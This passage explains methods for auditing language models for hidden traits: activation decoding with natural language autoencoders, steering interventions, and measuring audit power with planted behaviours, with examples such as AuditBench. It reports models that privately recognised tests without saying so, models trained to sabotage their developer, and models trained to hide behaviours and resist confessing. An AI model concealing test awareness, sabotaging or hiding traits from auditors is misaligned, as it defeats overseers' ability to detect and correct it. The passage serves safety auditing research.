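**Decoding** means looking for information that many units carry together. One way is to use the average activation difference. Another is the *natural language autoencoder*, introduced at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate rebuilding, so useful descriptions have to contain information about the activation.

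Researchers can use this method without guessing what the model is hiding. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without mentioning it. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that the measured rate of this awareness was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never mentioned being tested. But the control rate, measured in ordinary use, was 4%, so a rate just above 5% is weak evidence by itself. The rate also changed as expected when the researchers made the tests more realistic, which is stronger evidence.

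**Intervening** means changing the suspicious units or directions and checking whether the behaviour changes, with random directions as a control. This check is needed because a promising description doesn't establish that a feature affects the behaviour. In an experiment on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers gathered ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions. In each group, steering with only one of the features changed the model's answer to a given question. For "What is the color of a sapphire?", all three candidates appeared to be about blue.

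Researchers can measure how well a search finds hidden traits by planting traits in copies of the model and counting how many auditors find without being told what they are. They can include unaltered copies to measure false alarms. Anthropic did a version of this in January 2026, when it tested its pre-deployment audit on models trained to sabotage the company. The audit could catch an overt saboteur, but that is weak evidence about whether it could catch a subtle one.

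The planted traits need to be as hard to find as real ones might be. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours, some subtle and others obvious, and not to confess them. Models that learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against confession made auditing harder. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise argues that how easily researchers can interpret a planted behaviour depends strongly on how they trained the model to have it.

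*AuditBench* is also less favourable to internal methods than the activation-difference experiment. Its auditing agent did best with tools that only wrote varied prompts for the model, and several tools that worked well by themselves did not help the agent. The results most likely differ because the 33 models in the activation-difference experiment had unusually strong traces of their training. It therefore makes sense to use both approaches even when time is limited, since a good set of prompts takes little time to produce.

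Small tests of power also leave a lot of uncertainty. If a search finds all of $n$ planted traits, its true power could still be as low as $0.05^{1/n}$ at 95% confidence, which is 74% for ten traits and 90% for thirty. Power also affects how much a clean result lowers the probability that a model has a trait. If that probability starts at 10% and the search has no false alarms, a clean result lowers it to 6.3% at 39% power, the rate for chat access in the table, and to 1.0% at 91% power, the best rate there. But the 91% applies only to narrowly finetuned models that can be compared with the original. A useful audit report might therefore read: "We found 27 of 30 planted traits, none of which needed a trigger, and wrongly flagged one of 20 unaltered copies."
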